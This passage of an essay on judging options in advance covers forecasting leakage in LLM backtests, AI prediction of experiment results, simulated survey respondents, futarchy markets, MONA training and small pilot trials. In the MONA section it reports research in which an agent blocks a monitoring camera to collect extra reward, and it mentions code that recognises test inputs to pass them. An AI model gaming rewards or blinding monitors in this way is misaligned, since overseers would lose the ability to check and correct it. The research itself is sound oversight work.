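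When a language model is asked to forecast a past event, its training data often includes information about the outcome. For example, the data may cover both a company's loan and the later jump in its share price, as *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) explains. Telling the model to ignore later events doesn't solve the problem, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because models can't reliably identify which information is too recent.

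Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, found less obvious leaks. They searched for "jan 6" on web pages from before 2020 and got prominent results about American politics, although the attack on the Capitol that made the date famous happened in 2021. The choice of questions can also give away the answer. In 2021 it was reasonable to ask whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. But if a researcher includes that question in a 2025 test because it has already been settled, the answer must be no, since she would not have turned 100 until 2026. In one set of questions, at least 10% were trivial for similar reasons.

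Even a faint memory of the outcome can greatly improve a model's score. Suppose that, without any memory, a model would have forecast 40% for an event that then happened, giving a Brier score of 0.36. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09, which cuts the error by three quarters. Zhang and Stadie (2026) derive this pattern in general in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*.

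Researchers usually check whether outcomes have leaked into a model's training data by comparing its scores on events before and after those data end. Zhang and Stadie show that this doesn't work. They tested five leading models only on later events, whose outcomes the models could not have memorised. Four still did better on the earlier events in that set, probably because their knowledge was more up to date for those events. Adding more questions can't separate this effect from leaked answers, just as adding more patients to a study can't remove confounding. Researchers need an outside reference, such as a second model whose training data end before any of the events. They can then estimate the leak using difference-in-differences.

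Even a clean backtest mostly measures how well a system predicts what will happen, not what difference an option would make.

### Predicting and simulating experiments

Randomised trials do measure that difference, so a better test is whether AI can predict their results. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave AI models the registered plans of economics trials and asked how large each effect would be. She scored the forecasts against results that first appeared after the models' reported training cutoffs. Across 862 effects from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's average error was 0.098 standard deviations, compared with 0.122 for always predicting the average effect from the other papers.

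The models also estimated their own uncertainty fairly well. For five of the six, their 80% confidence range contained the reported result 75–83% of the time, and errors tended to be larger when the range was wider.

This is some of the best evidence that AI can help an overseer before a trial, but the errors are small partly because the effects are small. Astra's mean squared error was about half that of predicting no effect every time (0.021 compared with 0.040), and some of the remaining error comes from noise in the trials. Still, the average error of about 0.1 standard deviations is as large as the drug's effect in the earlier example, so a forecast of a small benefit may not show whether an option helps.

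The trials may also have been easier to predict than most. Vivalt chose trials with detailed plans, and could match only about a tenth of the questions drawn from those plans to a published result closely enough to use. A few papers with surprising results produced much of the prediction error, and an overseer would particularly want to know about such results in advance.

Another approach is to have a language model simulate the participants. Researchers give it profiles of invented people, ask how each would respond with and without the treatment, and compare the answers. The economist Steve Bickley describes a study led by Ashwini Ashokkumar that tested GPT-4 this way on 70 American survey experiments. It predicted well which treatments would work better, but its estimated effects were about twice the real ones. taz's *Der berechenbare Mensch* reports that it was also much less accurate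 on 15 large studies of field experiments. Some researchers therefore propose using simulations only to rank options, though *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that even the rankings are less fine-grained than they appear.

AI models that simulate people's answers realistically can still be wrong about a treatment's effects. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used three small, older models to simulate 59,508 people from 62 countries who had taken part in a climate experiment. The models predicted individual answers almost as well as standard regressions fitted to real data, but their errors about the treatments' effects were about twice as large. They did worse on people's actions than on their beliefs. The correlation between believing in climate change and taking action was 0.11 in the real data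 but 0.39 in one model's simulation, so that model seems to have overstated how much people act on their beliefs.

Simulations are also harder to trust for unfamiliar options. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) points out that researchers have often tested simulations on famous games, such as the prisoner's dilemma. Success on those games is weaker evidence of how well a model would predict behavior under new rules or incentives, which many policies are meant to introduce. Simulating more people would reduce noise but wouldn't correct mistaken assumptions about how people behave.

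### Conditional prediction markets

The economist Robin Hanson proposes letting traders make the forecast. Under his system, *futarchy*, elected representatives choose a measure of national welfare. Traders then bet on that measure in two markets for each proposed policy. Bets in the first market are refunded if the government rejects the policy, and bets in the second are refunded if it adopts the policy. The government adopts the policy if traders expect higher welfare with it than without it.

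Traders in a prediction market can profit by correcting mistakes in the price, and the price is available at once. But they aren't paid until the outcome is known, and few people want to tie up money for fifteen years, so markets on slow outcomes may attract little trading. Traders also have no reason to consider anything that the market's chosen measure omits.

The main objection is that these prices need not show what the policy would cause. Suppose a town is considering a flood barrier and opens two markets in future flood damage. Its river is equally likely to be dangerous or safe:

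| | Dangerous river | Safe river |
|---|---|---|
| Damage without a barrier | £100 million | £10 million |
| Damage with a barrier | £60 million | £6 million |

The barrier reduces damage by 40% whether or not the river is dangerous. But suppose engineers will privately tell the town which kind of river it has, and traders expect the town to build only if the river is dangerous. The traders will then predict £60 million of damage if the town builds and £10 million if it doesn't. Anyone who treated the difference between the two prices as the barrier's effect would wrongly conclude that it adds £50 million of damage. Adding more traders would not remove this confounding.

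Hanson thinks the town can manage the problem, for example by publishing what it knows before trading ends or by letting officials trade. A stricter solution is to decide some cases by lottery and cancel the trades on the rest. The prices should then reflect the barrier's effect, because the lottery's result doesn't depend on the river. But if the town decided one case in twenty this way, traders would get their money back in the other nineteen and have less reason to research the question. The town would also sometimes have to build a barrier it didn't want, or go without one it needed.

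### Rewarding steps that look good in advance

AI developers can also use early judgements to train a system. MONA, described earlier, does this by rewarding steps that the overseer expects to be useful, whatever happens later.

Farquhar and colleagues also ran an experiment in a simple grid world. An agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. An ordinary agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended, because blocking the camera earned it neither points nor approval.

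The researchers then added random errors to the approval. With large errors, an agent that considered only the next step often failed at the task. Planning a few steps ahead helped, but planning too far ahead brought back the camera trick. Even with very noisy approval, some intermediate distance gave good results. Researchers can find that distance in a toy world by watching which agents cheat, but with a real system they may not recognise the cheating.

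MONA removes the delay from training, but it covers only what the overseer thinks to consider. It also doesn't prevent single-step tricks, such as writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues suggest the overseer could base approval on prediction markets or whole research projects. Better forecasts would let the overseer approve more good options, though probably still not one like Move 37. Giving up such options is worthwhile only where an unfamiliar strategy could do serious harm.

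### Small, reversible trials

Trying an option on a small scale gives the overseer evidence and limits the damage if the option is bad. Suppose a scheme has a 30% chance of gaining a city £100 million and a 70% chance of losing it £60 million. Adopting it everywhere loses £12 million on average. If the city first tries the scheme in a twentieth of its area and expands it only if it is good, a bad scheme costs only £3 million and the average gain is about £28 million. Even if half of bad schemes pass the trial, the average gain is about £8 million.

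A one-year trial of the scheme will still miss any harm that takes ten years to appear. A small trial also gives noisier results than a large one, and without a comparison group it doesn't remove confounding. As with policy pilots, some effects appear only at full scale. The city should decide beforehand what result would end the trial, because by the time the results arrive, the scheme will have staff and supporters who want to keep it.

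Some options can't be tried on a small scale. Half a bridge carries no traffic, and a country can't try out a new currency for a week. Others can start small but may spread, such as engineered insects that could breed beyond the valley where scientists release them. Still others can't be reversed, however small they are. After publishing an AI model's weights (the numbers needed to run it), a developer can't recall the copies. The developer could first offer the model only through its own servers, where it can still switch the model off. That would reveal some dangers, but not what people would do with the model once they could retrain it.
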